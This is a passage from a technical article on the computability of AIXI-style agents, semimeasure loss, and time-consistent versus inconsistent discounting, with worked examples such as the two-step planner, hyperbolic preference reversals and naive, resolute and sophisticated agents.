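For the geometric discount with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, an agent of any age needs to look only 90 steps ahead. For the quadratic discount, an agent of age k has to look 99k steps ahead, which is 99,000 steps at age 1,000. For the near-harmonic discount, an agent of age 10 would have to plan up to about step 10^100. All these calculations are computable, but none is practical in general. With two actions and two possible percepts (observation and reward together), even 90 steps give 4^90, or about 10^54, histories.

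To find m, the agent needs to compute the remaining weight Γ_k as well as the individual weights, but Γ_k may not be computable even when the weights are. For example, suppose all programs are run in parallel and γ_t is 2^(−n), where program n is the t-th to halt. Each weight is computable and the total is finite, but the total isn't computable. If it were, we could tell whether program n halts by waiting until the programs that had already halted accounted for all but less than 2^(−n) of the total. Leike and Hutter state their result for computable discounts without mentioning this extra condition, but their proof relies on finding m. Γ_k is computable for the discounts in Hutter's comparison, so the proof works for them.

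### Why ties are hard and tolerance helps

Computing values to any precision is still not enough to choose an exactly optimal action. A sufficiently precise calculation can show that an action worth 0.7 is better than one worth 0.6999. But if both are worth exactly 0.7, no finite precision rules out a small difference between them, so the agent never learns that either action is optimal. In the button problem, this happens whenever program n never halts.

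An exactly optimal policy is nevertheless limit computable in this setting. With two actions, the agent provisionally picks one and switches, at most once, if the calculation ever shows that the other is better. More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that if the optimal value is at level Δn, some optimal policy is at level Δ(n+1), where the extra level is due entirely to detecting ties.

An agent that only has to be within ε of optimal doesn't have to detect ties. In the button problem, it can simulate program n until the remaining discount weight is at most ε times the weight at the time of the choice. If the program has halted by then, the agent can tell which button to press. If not, any payment will come so late that either button is within ε of optimal. Leike and Hutter prove that when the optimal value is Δn, some ε-optimal policy is also Δn.

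Their proof uses the same tolerance at every step, which is not quite enough, because small losses can add up. Suppose γ = 0.999, and the agent can start collecting a reward of 1 per step now or wait one more step. Starting now is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0.999. An agent that treats values within 0.01 of each other as equal may wait at every step, because it always faces the same choice. It then gets nothing, so it loses 1 in total, not 0.01. The theorem still holds, because the agent can reduce its tolerance over time, for example to ε/2^k at step k, which keeps the total loss within ε.

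### Environments that can stop

AIXI uses a mixture of all lower semicomputable environments. Some of the programs that define these environments stop producing percepts, for instance because they get stuck in an endless calculation. We can't leave them out, since no algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing percepts forever. The mixture is therefore a *semimeasure*, under which the probabilities of the possible continuations may sum to less than one.

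The missing amount is the *semimeasure loss*. If a history has probability 0.4 and its two possible continuations have probabilities 0.2 and 0.15, the loss at that history is 0.05. One interpretation is that the interaction ends there with probability 0.05. There are then two ways to define the value of a policy. Measured from the first step, they are

recursive value = (1/Γ_1) Σ E[γ_k r_k · A_k], with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3, …

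iterative value = (1/Γ_1) lim E[(γ_1 r_1 + … + γ_m r_m) · A_m] as m → ∞,

where A_k is 1 if the interaction is still going at step k, when r_k arrives, and 0 otherwise. The recursive value counts every reward that the agent receives before the interaction ends. The iterative value counts a reward only if the interaction goes on forever. Under a proper measure the interaction never ends, so the two values are equal.

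Hutter originally used the iterative value to define AIXI with an infinite horizon. Leike and Hutter show how this can go wrong with an example in which action α gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while action β gives 0.001 and lets it continue with no further rewards. The recursive value is higher for α. The iterative value of α is 0, because no history in which the agent takes α lasts forever, so an agent that maximises the iterative value takes β and gets a thousandth of the reward it would get from α. Leike and Hutter describe this as conditioning on surviving forever, but it differs from ordinary conditional probability because the iterative value doesn't scale up the probabilities of the histories that survive.

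The iterative value is also harder to compute. When rewards are non-negative, adding a step never lowers the recursive sum. We can therefore approximate the sum from below, and dividing by the probability of the history so far gives a limit-computable value. But adding a step can lower the iterative sum, because rewards already counted drop out if the interaction ends. To show that its limit exceeds a given number, we must show that the sum exceeds that number at arbitrarily late steps, which is a statement of the form "for every i there is a k".

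### The levels for AIXI

The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds, with the lower bounds in brackets. "Infinite lifetime" means a summable discount whose remaining sum is never zero, and "finite lifetime" means equal weights up to step m.

| Environment | Value | Lifetime | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known measure | Either | Either | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| Known semimeasure | Recursive | Either | Δ3 (Π2-hard) | Δ2 (Σ1-hard) |
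| Known semimeasure | Iterative | Finite | Δ3 (Π2-hard) | Δ2 (Σ1-hard) |
| Known semimeasure | Iterative | Infinite | Δ4 (Σ3-hard) | Δ3 (Π2-hard) |
| AIXI's mixture | Recursive | Either | Δ3 (Σ1-hard) | Δ2 (Σ1-hard) |
| AIXI's mixture | Iterative | Finite | Δ3 (Σ1-hard) | Δ2 (Σ1-hard) |
| AIXI's mixture | Iterative | Infinite | Δ4 (Π2-hard) | Δ3 (Π2-hard) |

The lower bounds hold for specially constructed environments or, for AIXI, specially constructed universal computers, on which its prior depends. The finite-lifetime results concern a program that receives the lifetime m as input and has to produce the policy. For any single m, the policy is a finite table of actions, so some program contains the whole table.

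An infinite lifetime raises the policy's level in the arithmetical hierarchy by one under the iterative value, but makes no difference under the recursive value. Leike and Hutter (2017) use the recursive value throughout *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* and call it arguably the correct one.

According to both papers' abstracts, AIXI is not limit computable. The table supports this for the iterative value with an infinite lifetime, at least on some universal computers. For the recursive value, the lower bound for an exactly optimal policy is only Σ1-hardness, and limit-computable policies can be Σ1-hard. So these bounds don't settle whether an exactly optimal policy for the recursive value can be limit computable.

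AIXI's infinite-horizon policy is not computable, whichever universal computer defines it. If it were, a computable environment could simulate AIXI and give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, then reward 1 at every step from the first deviation on. AIXI's mixture would give this environment some positive weight w. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, which are all 0 here, so the value it expects from that policy would eventually fall below w. But deviating would have an expected value of at least w, because the environment fits everything that has happened and so has lost none of its weight. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

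Allowing a small loss doesn't solve this problem, although it did in the button problem. There, the environment ran program n in real time, so a program that took a billion steps to halt produced its reward a billion steps later, when the discount weight was tiny. An environment that is a semimeasure can run the program until it halts before giving the next percept. The reward then arrives at the next step with its full weight, however long the program ran. If the program never halts, the next percept never comes and its probability is lost.

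Leike and Hutter use this to show that some ε-optimal versions of AIXI are Σ1-hard. In their environment, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise ends the interaction. They choose a universal computer that gives this environment so much weight that the better action's value always exceeds the other's by at least 1/8. Any policy whose value is within 1/9 of the best must then choose correctly for every n, so its choices show which programs halt.

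ε-optimal recursive AIXI is still limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that any model of a perfect agent should meet this standard, because a model that no ordinary computer can approximate is useless in practice. It is a weak standard, however. A program can produce a provisional action for each history, and the action will eventually stop changing, but at no point can we be sure that it has.

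### What the lost probability means

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the semimeasure loss with a "perilous" environment. At each step, a cautious action pays 1, and a risky action pays 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always being cautious is worth 1. An agent that always takes the risk is still there to collect its k-th reward with probability 2^(−k), so the recursive value of this policy is

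2 (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2 · 1/3 = 2/3.

Taking the risk once and being cautious afterwards is worth 1/2 × (1/2 · 2 + 1/2 · 1) = 0.75, so the best policy is never to take it.

This calculation treats the end of the interaction as the end of all reward. Wyeth and Hutter report that *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) made this interpretation precise by equating the semimeasure loss with the probability of entering a state where the reward is zero forever. The 2016 paper also studied what an agent comes to believe about its chance of death, and found that agents with negative rewards may be suicidal.

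In the perilous environment, subtracting a constant from every reward can make always taking the risk better than always being cautious. If we subtract 3, the cautious action gives a reward of −2 and the risky one −1. Always being cautious then has value −2, and always taking the risk has value −1/3, because death ends the penalties. The ranking can reverse even without negative rewards. If we subtract only 1, the rewards are 0 for caution and 1 for risk, and the values are 0 and 1/3. Such shifts don't change the ranking under a proper measure, but they can here because the reward after death stays at zero.

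Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may have failed as a predictor, in which case the lost probability represents ignorance about what comes next. They instead consider every probability distribution that assigns the lost probability to some continuation of the history. They value each policy under the distribution where it does worst, and the agent picks the policy with the highest such value.

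The tool is the *Choquet integral*, which takes an average even when probabilities don't sum to one. For each number b ≥ 0, it takes the probability that the total reward is guaranteed to be at least b, then adds up these probabilities over all b. Lost probability counts towards the probability for b only if every possible continuation would give a total reward of at least b.

If a reward of 0 is possible and no reward is negative, the worst continuation gives no reward, and the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. But in the perilous environment the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet value of the risky policy is then higher than 2/3. Its exact value is 4/3. The table compares the Choquet integral with other treatments of the lost probability, including normalisation, which rescales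 the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.

| Treatment of lost probability | Always cautious | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| No further reward (recursive value) | 1 | 2/3 |
| Earlier rewards don't count either (iterative value) | 1 | 0 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Worst continuation, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescaling (normalisation) | 1 | 2 |

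If we interpret the loss as ignorance, the ranking of the actions no longer depends on where zero lies. Subtracting 1 from every possible reward changes the worst-case values from 1 and 4/3 to 0 and 1/3, so risk is still better by 1/3. But the values now depend on which rewards count as possible. Adding a reward of 0 to the original list reverses the ranking, even if neither action ever gives that reward.

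The Choquet integral also makes the optimal value at the start lower semicomputable whenever utility is continuous and lower semicomputable. The death reading doesn't always guarantee this, for example when rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this advantage doesn't directly improve the result for ε-optimal AIXI, for which a limit-computable value was already enough. But lower semicomputability can help to prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, converges to AIXI.

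Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and they suggest looking instead for a philosophically justified normalisation. In the perilous environment, normalisation would make the agent ignore the danger, which is a serious mistake if the interaction can end.

### Planning without a discount

Truncation fails without a discount because a payment counts in full however late it arrives. In the button problem, pressing the paying button is worth 1 and pressing the wrong one is worth 0, so even a deterministic policy that is only within 0.4 of the best must press the paying button whenever there is one. The self-reference argument shows that no program can follow such a policy.

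The environment in the button problem needs unlimited memory because it has to run arbitrary programs. But even with finitely many states, there may be no algorithm for planning without a discount if the agent can't see which state it is in. Such an environment is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP. Leike and Hutter cite Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, for the result that planning in POMDPs is undecidable. For instance, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold when there is no discount. Efficient algorithms exist when the agent can see the state.

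Hidden states make planning harder because the agent has to act on its beliefs, and there can be infinitely many beliefs even with two states. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing. Action A leaves the state alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it to 0. Action B leaves it alone with probability 1/2 and otherwise sets it to 1. If b is the probability that the state is 1, then A changes b to b/2, and B changes it to b/2 + 1/2. Starting from b = 0, the actions B, B, A give 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which are 0.1, 0.11 and 0.011 in binary. The digits after the point list the actions, latest first, with 0 for A and 1 for B. A single probability can therefore encode a sequence of actions of any length, so a planner can't reduce the problem to a finite list of situations.

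With a geometric discount, truncating the horizon gives a plan whose value is within ε of the best for POMDPs too, as long as the discount factor and the transition probabilities are computable. But if the best value exactly equals a threshold, computing it to any finite precision cannot settle whether it exceeds that threshold.

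## The two-step planner that never acts, and time-inconsistent discounting

In the delay problem, where stopping after n waits gives a reward of (n+1)/(n+2), Lattimore and Hutter's two-step planner always has a best plan but never carries it out. It gives equal weight to the current reward and the next one, and no weight to later rewards.

At the first step, the two-step planner can stop for a reward of 1/2, or wait once and then stop for 2/3, so it plans to wait once. At the second step, stopping gives 2/3 and waiting once more gives 3/4, so it again plans to wait once. This repeats at every step, so the planner never stops and gets no reward. A geometric agent with γ = 0.95 keeps to its plan, because each wait divides the values of all the remaining stopping times by the same factor, 0.95.

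| Waits so far | Two-step planner's plan | Geometric agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait once, then stop | Wait three times, then stop |
| 1 | Wait once, then stop | Wait twice, then stop |
| 2 | Wait once, then stop | Wait once, then stop |
| 3 | Wait once, then stop | Stop now |

A longer horizon doesn't help. An agent that gives equal weight to the next 1,000 rewards always plans to wait 999 times before stopping, so it never stops either. An agent that counts only the current reward does better than both, because it stops at once and gets a reward of 1/2.

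The two-step planner never acts because it weights the rewards within its horizon equally, so postponing a reward doesn't reduce its value as long as it stays within the horizon. If the planner gives the next reward a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, it waits twice and then acts. A geometric agent with γ = 0.9 does the same.

Lattimore and Hutter call the planner's behaviour an example of the worst that inconsistent discounting can cause. They add that agents with a constant horizon are nevertheless common, for instance in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth. These programs seem to have serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games have rewards like those of the delay problem.

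### Preferences that reverse as time passes

People's choices between sums of money can show a similar pattern. Suppose someone gives a reward s weeks away the *hyperbolic* weight 1/(1+s). To her, $20 now is worth 20 and $50 in three weeks is worth 50/4 = 12.5, so she takes the $20. If we delay both payments by three years, or 156 weeks, the $20 is worth 20/157 ≈ 0.13 and the $50 is worth 50/160 ≈ 0.31, so she prefers the $50.

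If she keeps using these weights, she will prefer the $50 until one week before the $20 is due, when both options are worth the same (20/2 = 50/5 = 10). After that, she will prefer the $20.

This can't happen with geometric weights. The $50 always arrives three weeks after the $20, so its weight is always γ³ times the weight of the $20. She therefore prefers the $50 at every distance if γ³ is above 0.4 (γ above about 0.737 per week), and the $20 at every distance if γ³ is below 0.4.

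According to Lattimore and Hutter, many people express the preferences in this example. They cite a 1994 experiment by Green and colleagues, although Collins, in *Exponential discounting anomalies*, describes the choice in that experiment as $20 now or $50 in three months. In another experiment, reported in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter.

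### When later selves agree with the first

We can find out which discounts avoid such reversals by treating the agent at each step as a separate self with its own weights. Let w_k(t) be the weight that the self at step k gives to a reward at step t. For the two-step planner, w_k(t) is 1 when t is k or k+1, and 0 for later steps. For a geometric agent, we can use w_k(t) = γ^t.

Discounting is *time-consistent* if, in every environment, all later selves rank the policies still open to them as the first self did. Lattimore and Hutter prove that this holds exactly when, for every step k, there is a positive number α_k such that

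w_k(t) = α_k w_1(t) for all t ≥ k.

In other words, each later self's weights on the remaining steps are a positive multiple of the first self's.

One direction is immediate. If self k's weights are α_k times the first self's, then self k values the remaining rewards at α_k times the first self's value, so both selves have the same ranking.

For the other direction, suppose that self k's weights are not a positive multiple of the first self's. This can happen in two ways.

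- One self gives some step t a positive weight and the other gives it zero. If the agent can choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0 at step t, one self has a strict preference and the other is indifferent.
- Both selves give positive weight to the same steps, but for some steps t₁ and t₂ the ratio w(t₂)/w(t₁) differs between them. Pick a number r strictly between the two ratios, and let the agent choose at step k between a reward of r at t₁ and a reward of 1 at t₂. A self prefers the reward at t₁ exactly when r is greater than its own ratio. Since r lies between the ratios, the two selves disagree.

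If r is greater than 1, dividing both rewards by r keeps them between 0 and 1 without changing either preference, which completes the proof.

In an earlier 2011 proof, Lattimore and Hutter instead choose the two rewards so that the first self is indifferent between them. A consistent later self must also be indifferent, so its ratio must equal the first self's.

The choice between $20 and $50 is an example of this construction. Three years ahead, the ratio of the weights is 157/160, or about 0.98. On the day the $20 is due, it is 1/4. The ratio of the payments, 20/50 = 0.4, lies between these two values.

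The theorem guarantees that inconsistent weights lead to disagreement in some environment, but the disagreement may be trivial in others. Suppose an agent in the delay problem gives a reward s steps away the weight 1/(1 + 0.001s). At the start it plans to wait 31 times, but it stops after 30. This change of plan reduces its total discounted reward, measured by its original weights, by less than 0.00001.

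### Weights that depend only on delay must be geometric

The best-known consequence of this condition is that if weights depend only on the delay before a reward, planning is consistent only if the weights are geometric. The economist Robert Strotz showed this in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), long before the general theorem.

With the general theorem, the derivation takes a few lines. Let w(s) be the weight of a reward s steps away, so that w_k(t) = w(t−k). Comparing the self at step 2 with the first self gives

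w(t−2) = α₂ w(t−1) for all t ≥ 2.

Each extra step of delay therefore divides the weight by α₂. Writing γ for 1/α₂, we get

w(s) = w(0) γ^s.

So the weights are geometric. Consistency alone allows γ to be 1 or more, but the weights are summable only if γ is below 1.

Strotz considered a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period of continuous time. In the best plan, the discounted benefit of a little more consumption is the same at every date, since otherwise she could gain by moving consumption between dates. If she plans again later, the same condition must hold with delays measured from the new date. The old plan satisfies both conditions only if the discount function falls at the same percentage rate at every delay, which makes it geometric. In Strotz's example, a person dividing consumption between 1957 and 1958 will make the same decision in 1956 and in 1957 if the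 importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same both times.

Despite this result, non-geometric weights can also be consistent if they depend on dates as well as delays. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on September 26. He may value it because the day is a certain distance away, or because it is his birthday. If only the birthday matters, the weight doesn't change as the day approaches. Strotz's model allows for such effects, but puts them in the benefit of consumption at each date and not in the discount function.

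Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves a continuous-time counterpart of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. Drouhin's theorem covers both kinds of effect, because it allows the benefit of consumption to depend in any smooth way on the dates of consumption and of the decision. Choices are time-consistent if and only if the decision date enters only as a separate factor that multiplies the benefit.

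### Power weights tied to age or to delay

The difference between dates and delays is easy to miss with power weights. Consider these two agents:

- The age-based agent gives a reward at step t the weight 1/t², whatever the current step.
- The delay-based agent gives a reward s steps away the weight 1/(1+s)².

At step 1, a reward at step t is t−1 steps away, so both agents give it the weight 1/t². They therefore rank all policies the same way at the start, but only the age-based agent is time-consistent.

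Suppose both agents will choose at step 11 between an immediate reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1 at step 12. At step 1, both agents give a reward at step 12 (11/12)² ≈ 0.84 times the weight of a reward at step 11, so both plan to wait for the larger reward. At step 11, the age-based agent still uses the ratio 0.84 and waits, but the delay-based agent now uses 1/4 and takes the 0.5.

The age-based agent can still treat similar offers differently at different ages. If we offer it 0.5 now or 1 at the next step, it takes the 0.5 at ages 1 and 2 and waits from age 3 on. At age 1 it already preferred to wait on any such offer made at age 3 or later, so it hasn't changed its plan. Its effective horizon can therefore grow without making it inconsistent.

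*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) distinguishes three properties of preferences between two dated payments. Preferences are *stationary* if, on any given day, delaying both payments equally never changes the choice. They are *time-invariant* if the person would answer a question such as "now or in a week?" the same way on any day. They are *time-consistent* if the choice between payments on two fixed dates never changes as the dates approach. Halevy proves that any two of these properties imply the third.

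| Weight at step k of a reward at step t | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric: γ^(t−k) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power by delay: 1/(1+t−k)² | No | Yes | No |
| Equal weights on the next H rewards | No | Yes | No |
| Power by age: 1/t² | No | No | Yes |
| Equal weights up to a fixed step m | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric, with γ changing with age | Yes | No | No |

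The distinction also affects how we should interpret the experiments on preference reversal. Someone may prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. She can hold both preferences on the same day without contradicting herself. These preferences imply a later change of plan only if they are time-invariant.

Halevy tested this with first-year economics students, who chose between a payment of either $10 or $100 on one date and a similar amount a week later. At the start, they chose between payments today and next week, and between payments in four and five weeks. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, when the earlier payment had become immediate. More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices, as did about half of the inconsistent students. So a reversal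 between questions asked on the same day is an unreliable sign that someone will change her plans.

### How much a small inconsistency can cost

A computer that stores geometric weights rounds them, which may make them slightly time-inconsistent. Lattimore and Hutter's continuity theorem shows that such small errors can't cause large losses.

Let D_k be the total difference between the weights of selves k and k+1 on the steps after k:

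D_k = Σ |w_k(t) − w_{k+1}(t)|, with the sum running over t = k+1, k+2, …

Choose any ε ≥ 0, and let m be the first step from which no policy can collect more than ε in expectation, measured by the first self's weights. Suppose that each self takes the first action of its own best plan. Compared with the policy that the first self considers best, the resulting behaviour costs the first self at most

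ε + D_1 + D_2 + … + D_{m−1}.

To prove this, let π_k be the policy that follows the agent's actual behaviour before step k and self k's best plan from then on, so π_1 is self 1's best plan. We start with the advantage of π_1 over π_m, measured by self 1's weights, and change the weights and the policy one step at a time.

Replacing self k's weights with self k+1's changes the advantage of π_k over π_m by at most D_k, because the two policies act alike up to step k and their expected rewards at any later step differ by at most 1. Under the new weights, π_{k+1} is at least as good as π_k, so we can replace π_k with π_{k+1} without reducing the advantage. After m−1 rounds, we are comparing π_m with itself, so the advantage is zero. The first self's advantage from following π_1 instead of π_m is therefore at most D_1 + … + D_{m−1}. The agent's actual behaviour differs from π_m only from step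 m on, which lowers its value to the first self by at most a further ε.

The bound depends on how we scale each self's weights. With geometric discounting, all selves agree, and every D_k is zero if we write the weights as γ^t. Writing them as γ^(t−k) leaves the preferences unchanged but makes every D_k equal to 1, so the bound is useless. We should therefore choose scales that make successive selves' weights as similar as possible.

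A more practical use of the theorem concerns planning with a limited look-ahead. Suppose the weights are 0.9^t, but each self counts only the next 50 rewards, starting with the current one. If an agent could collect a reward of 1 at every step forever, the full weights would give a total of 9. Self k+1 counts one reward that self k ignores, at step k+50, so D_k = 0.9^(k+50). The first self counts nothing from step 51 on, so we can take ε = 0 and m = 51. The loss is then at most

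0.9^51 + 0.9^52 + … + 0.9^100 ≈ 0.046,

or about 0.5% of the possible total. This measures the loss by the first self's shortened weights. The rewards after step 50 could add at most another 0.046 under the full weights, so the loss compared with full geometric planning is below 0.1.

For the two-step planner, by contrast, each D_k is 1 and m is 3, so the bound is 2. The first self counts only two rewards, which total at most 2 in any environment, so the bound is uninformative. In the delay problem, the first self actually loses 2/3, the reward it planned to collect at the second step.

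### An example where nearly everything is lost

Lattimore and Hutter also construct a family of examples in which the loss is almost as large as the bound. In one of them, an agent moves along a path for up to 12 steps and can leave it at any step. If it leaves at step k, it gets a reward of 1 − 0.01^(k−1) at that step and at every later step up to step 11. This reward is 0 for leaving at step 1, 0.99 for leaving at step 2, 0.9999 for leaving at step 3, and slightly more for leaving at each later step. If the agent never leaves, it gets only a reward of 0.01 at step 12.

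Each self ignores its current reward and gives weight 1 to every later reward up to step 11. The only exception is the self at step 11, which gives weight 0.01 to the reward at step 12.

The first self plans to leave at step 2 and collect 0.99 ten times, for a total of 9.9. But the self at step 2 ignores that step's reward. For that self, leaving now is worth 9 × 0.99 = 8.91, and leaving at step 3 is worth 9 × 0.9999 = 8.9991, so it stays on the path. The selves at steps 3 to 10 postpone leaving for the same reason. The self at step 11 values only the reward at step 12, so it stays as well.

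The agent ends up with a reward of 0.01 at step 12, which the first self doesn't count. The first self therefore loses all of the 9.9 it expected, close to the theorem's bound of 10.02. Every self gains very little by postponing, but the first self loses another reward of nearly 1 each time. Lattimore and Hutter leave open which environment causes the greatest loss for a given set of weights.

### Simulations in AIXIjs

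*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tests geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts in the AIXIjs software. At each step, the agent can either take an immediate reward of 4 or make the next of six consecutive moves towards a reward of 1,000. The first five moves give no reward, and taking the 4 sends the agent back to the beginning.

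The agent knew the environment, so it didn't have to learn. It planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates each action's value by simulating many possible futures. For geometric and hyperbolic weights, the agent looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples per decision. For power weights, it looked 7 steps ahead and used 100,000 samples. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the one the agent had planned one step earlier.

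The experiments varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0 for the geometric weights. The hyperbolic weights were 1/(1+κs) for a delay of s steps, with κ between 1.0 and 3.0. The power weights were t^(−1.01) and depended on the agent's age. Each run lasted 200 steps.

| Discount | Reported behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ up to 0.4 | Keeps taking the 4 | 792 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | Switches erratically | Not reported |
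| Geometric, γ from 0.6 | Keeps going for the 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ below 1.8 | Keeps going for the 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Takes the 4, always planning to go for the 1,000 next | 792 |
| Hyperbolic, κ above 1.8 | Keeps taking the 4 | 792 |
| Power | Takes the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually switches | 15,412 |

The table gives the two hyperbolic ranges as they appear in the conference abstract by Lamont and colleagues. The full paper reverses them, but the abstract's version agrees with their formula, since a larger κ makes the agent less patient.

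At κ = 1.8, all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the 4 once more and then make the six moves, so it procrastinated forever, like the two-step planner. Lamont and colleagues recorded no inconsistent actions for any other value of κ, or for geometric and power weights. They conclude that the results match the theory, with suitable search settings.

The published weights don't fully support that conclusion. The reward of 1,000 is five steps away at the start, so for κ = 1.8 it is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100. Taking the reward of 4 on each of ten steps is worth only about 9, and postponing the six moves by one step gives about 89. An exact planner would therefore start the six moves immediately, as it would for every other κ in the experiment.

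The other discounts show similar discrepancies. With γ = 0.4, the 1,000 is worth about 10.2 at the start, compared with 6.7 for taking the 4 forever. With the power weights, the 1,000 is worth about 164 at age 1, compared with about 10 for taking the 4 on each of the seven steps the search covers. An exact planner with these weights would therefore go for the 1,000 from the beginning, so the growing horizon doesn't explain why the simulated agent took the 4 for about 100 steps. The approximate search or its code must have contributed to the results.

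Exact planning does lead to procrastination in this environment, but only with a larger κ. With κ = 10 and a ten-step horizon, starting the six moves now is worth about 19.8, while taking the 4 first and starting at the next step is worth about 20.5. The agent therefore takes the 4 and faces the same choice at the next step.

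## Agents that foresee their own changes of plan

The two-step planner never stops because at every step it expects to follow its current plan at the next step. An agent that knows its weights will change can avoid this mistake by committing to its first plan or by predicting what it will do later.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define three kinds of agent:

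- A *naive* agent works out its best plan afresh at every step, using its current weights, and takes the first action of that plan.
- A *resolute* agent always uses its first self's weights, so it keeps to its first plan.
- A *sophisticated* agent treats its later selves as other players. It picks the action that is best by its current weights, given what those selves will do.

If the discounting is time-consistent, all three are optimal. A resolute agent whose weights depend on delay behaves exactly like an agent whose weights depend on dates, because it measures every delay from the start.

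### Three agents on one path

An example from Lattimore and Hutter distinguishes the three. At the first step, the agent can go down for a reward of 4 and nothing afterwards, or go right for a reward of 1. If it goes right, it can take a reward of 3 at the second step, or 1 at the second step and 3 at the third. The first self gives the three steps the weights 2, 1 and 2. The second self gives steps two and three the weights 3 and 1.

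| Choice | Rewards | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 4, 0, 0 | 2·4 = 8 | (never gets to choose) |
| Right, then take the 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 2·1 + 1·3 = 5 | 3·3 = 9 |
| Right, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 2·1 + 1·1 + 2·3 = 9 | 3·1 + 1·3 = 6 |

The naive agent goes right because it expects 9, but its second self takes the 3 and the first self ends up with 5. The resolute agent goes right, waits and gets 9. The sophisticated agent sees that going right will yield only 5, so it goes down for 8.

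(The article by Lattimore and Hutter has a slip here. It compares the second self's value for taking the 3 with the first self's value for waiting. Both are 9, so the strict inequality it prints is false. The right comparison is 9 against 6, and their conclusion stands.)

If the first self could remove the option of taking the 3, it would get 9 instead of 8. It would give up as much as half a unit of reward at the first step to do this, because that step has weight 2. Lattimore and Hutter call such a move *precommitment*, and give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the alcohol away in the morning. A sophisticated agent gives up reward to precommit when it gains more than it loses, but a naive agent sees no reason to do so because it expects to wait anyway.

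Skalse and Abate's example is a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, the sophisticated agent never buys it, and the naive agent buys it but doesn't exercise.

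### Why an equilibrium exists

A sophisticated policy is a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which means that after any history, no single self can do better under its own weights by changing its action while the others keep to the policy. If there is a last step, we can find such a policy by working backwards. The last self picks its best action after every history, the self before it picks its best action given those choices, and so on.

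An agent that acts forever has no last self to start from. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium still exists, under the same conditions as their existence proof for optimal policies. One of these conditions, the limit on late rewards, must hold for each self's weights. The proof has three steps.

1. **Truncate the rewards.** For each T, replace every reward after step T with zero and solve the problem backwards. Call the resulting policy π_T. Its actions after step T don't matter and can be arbitrary.

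2. **Take a convergent subsequence.** The space of policies is compact, so some subsequence of the π_T converges to a policy π.

3. **Pass to the limit.** Let π′ be a policy that differs from π only in what self k does, and let π′_T be π_T with self k's actions replaced by those in π′. After any given history, since π_T is an equilibrium of the truncated problem,

 V_k^T(π_T) ≥ V_k^T(π′_T),

 where V_k^T is self k's value with the truncated rewards. Along the subsequence, π_T converges to π and π′_T to π′. Values are continuous, so the untruncated values of these policies converge to V_k(π) and V_k(π′). Truncation changes each value by at most what self k could still collect after step T, which shrinks to zero. Therefore V_k(π) ≥ V_k(π′), and self k doesn't gain by deviating.

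The condition on late rewards concerns expectations taken at the first step, but self k chooses after a particular history. If some policy reaches that history with probability p > 0, the late rewards that self k can expect are at most 1/p times the original bound, so they also shrink to zero.

### The two-step planner has two equilibria

In the delay problem, self k of the two-step planner can stop for a reward of k/(k+1). If the next self will stop, waiting gives self k a larger reward, (k+1)/(k+2). If the next self will wait, waiting gives self k no reward within its two-step horizon. So each self stops exactly when the next one waits.

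Lattimore and Hutter point out that exactly two policies fit this pattern. One stops at every odd step, so the agent stops immediately and gets 1/2. The other stops at every even step, so the agent waits once and gets 2/3. Both do better than the naive planner, which gets zero.

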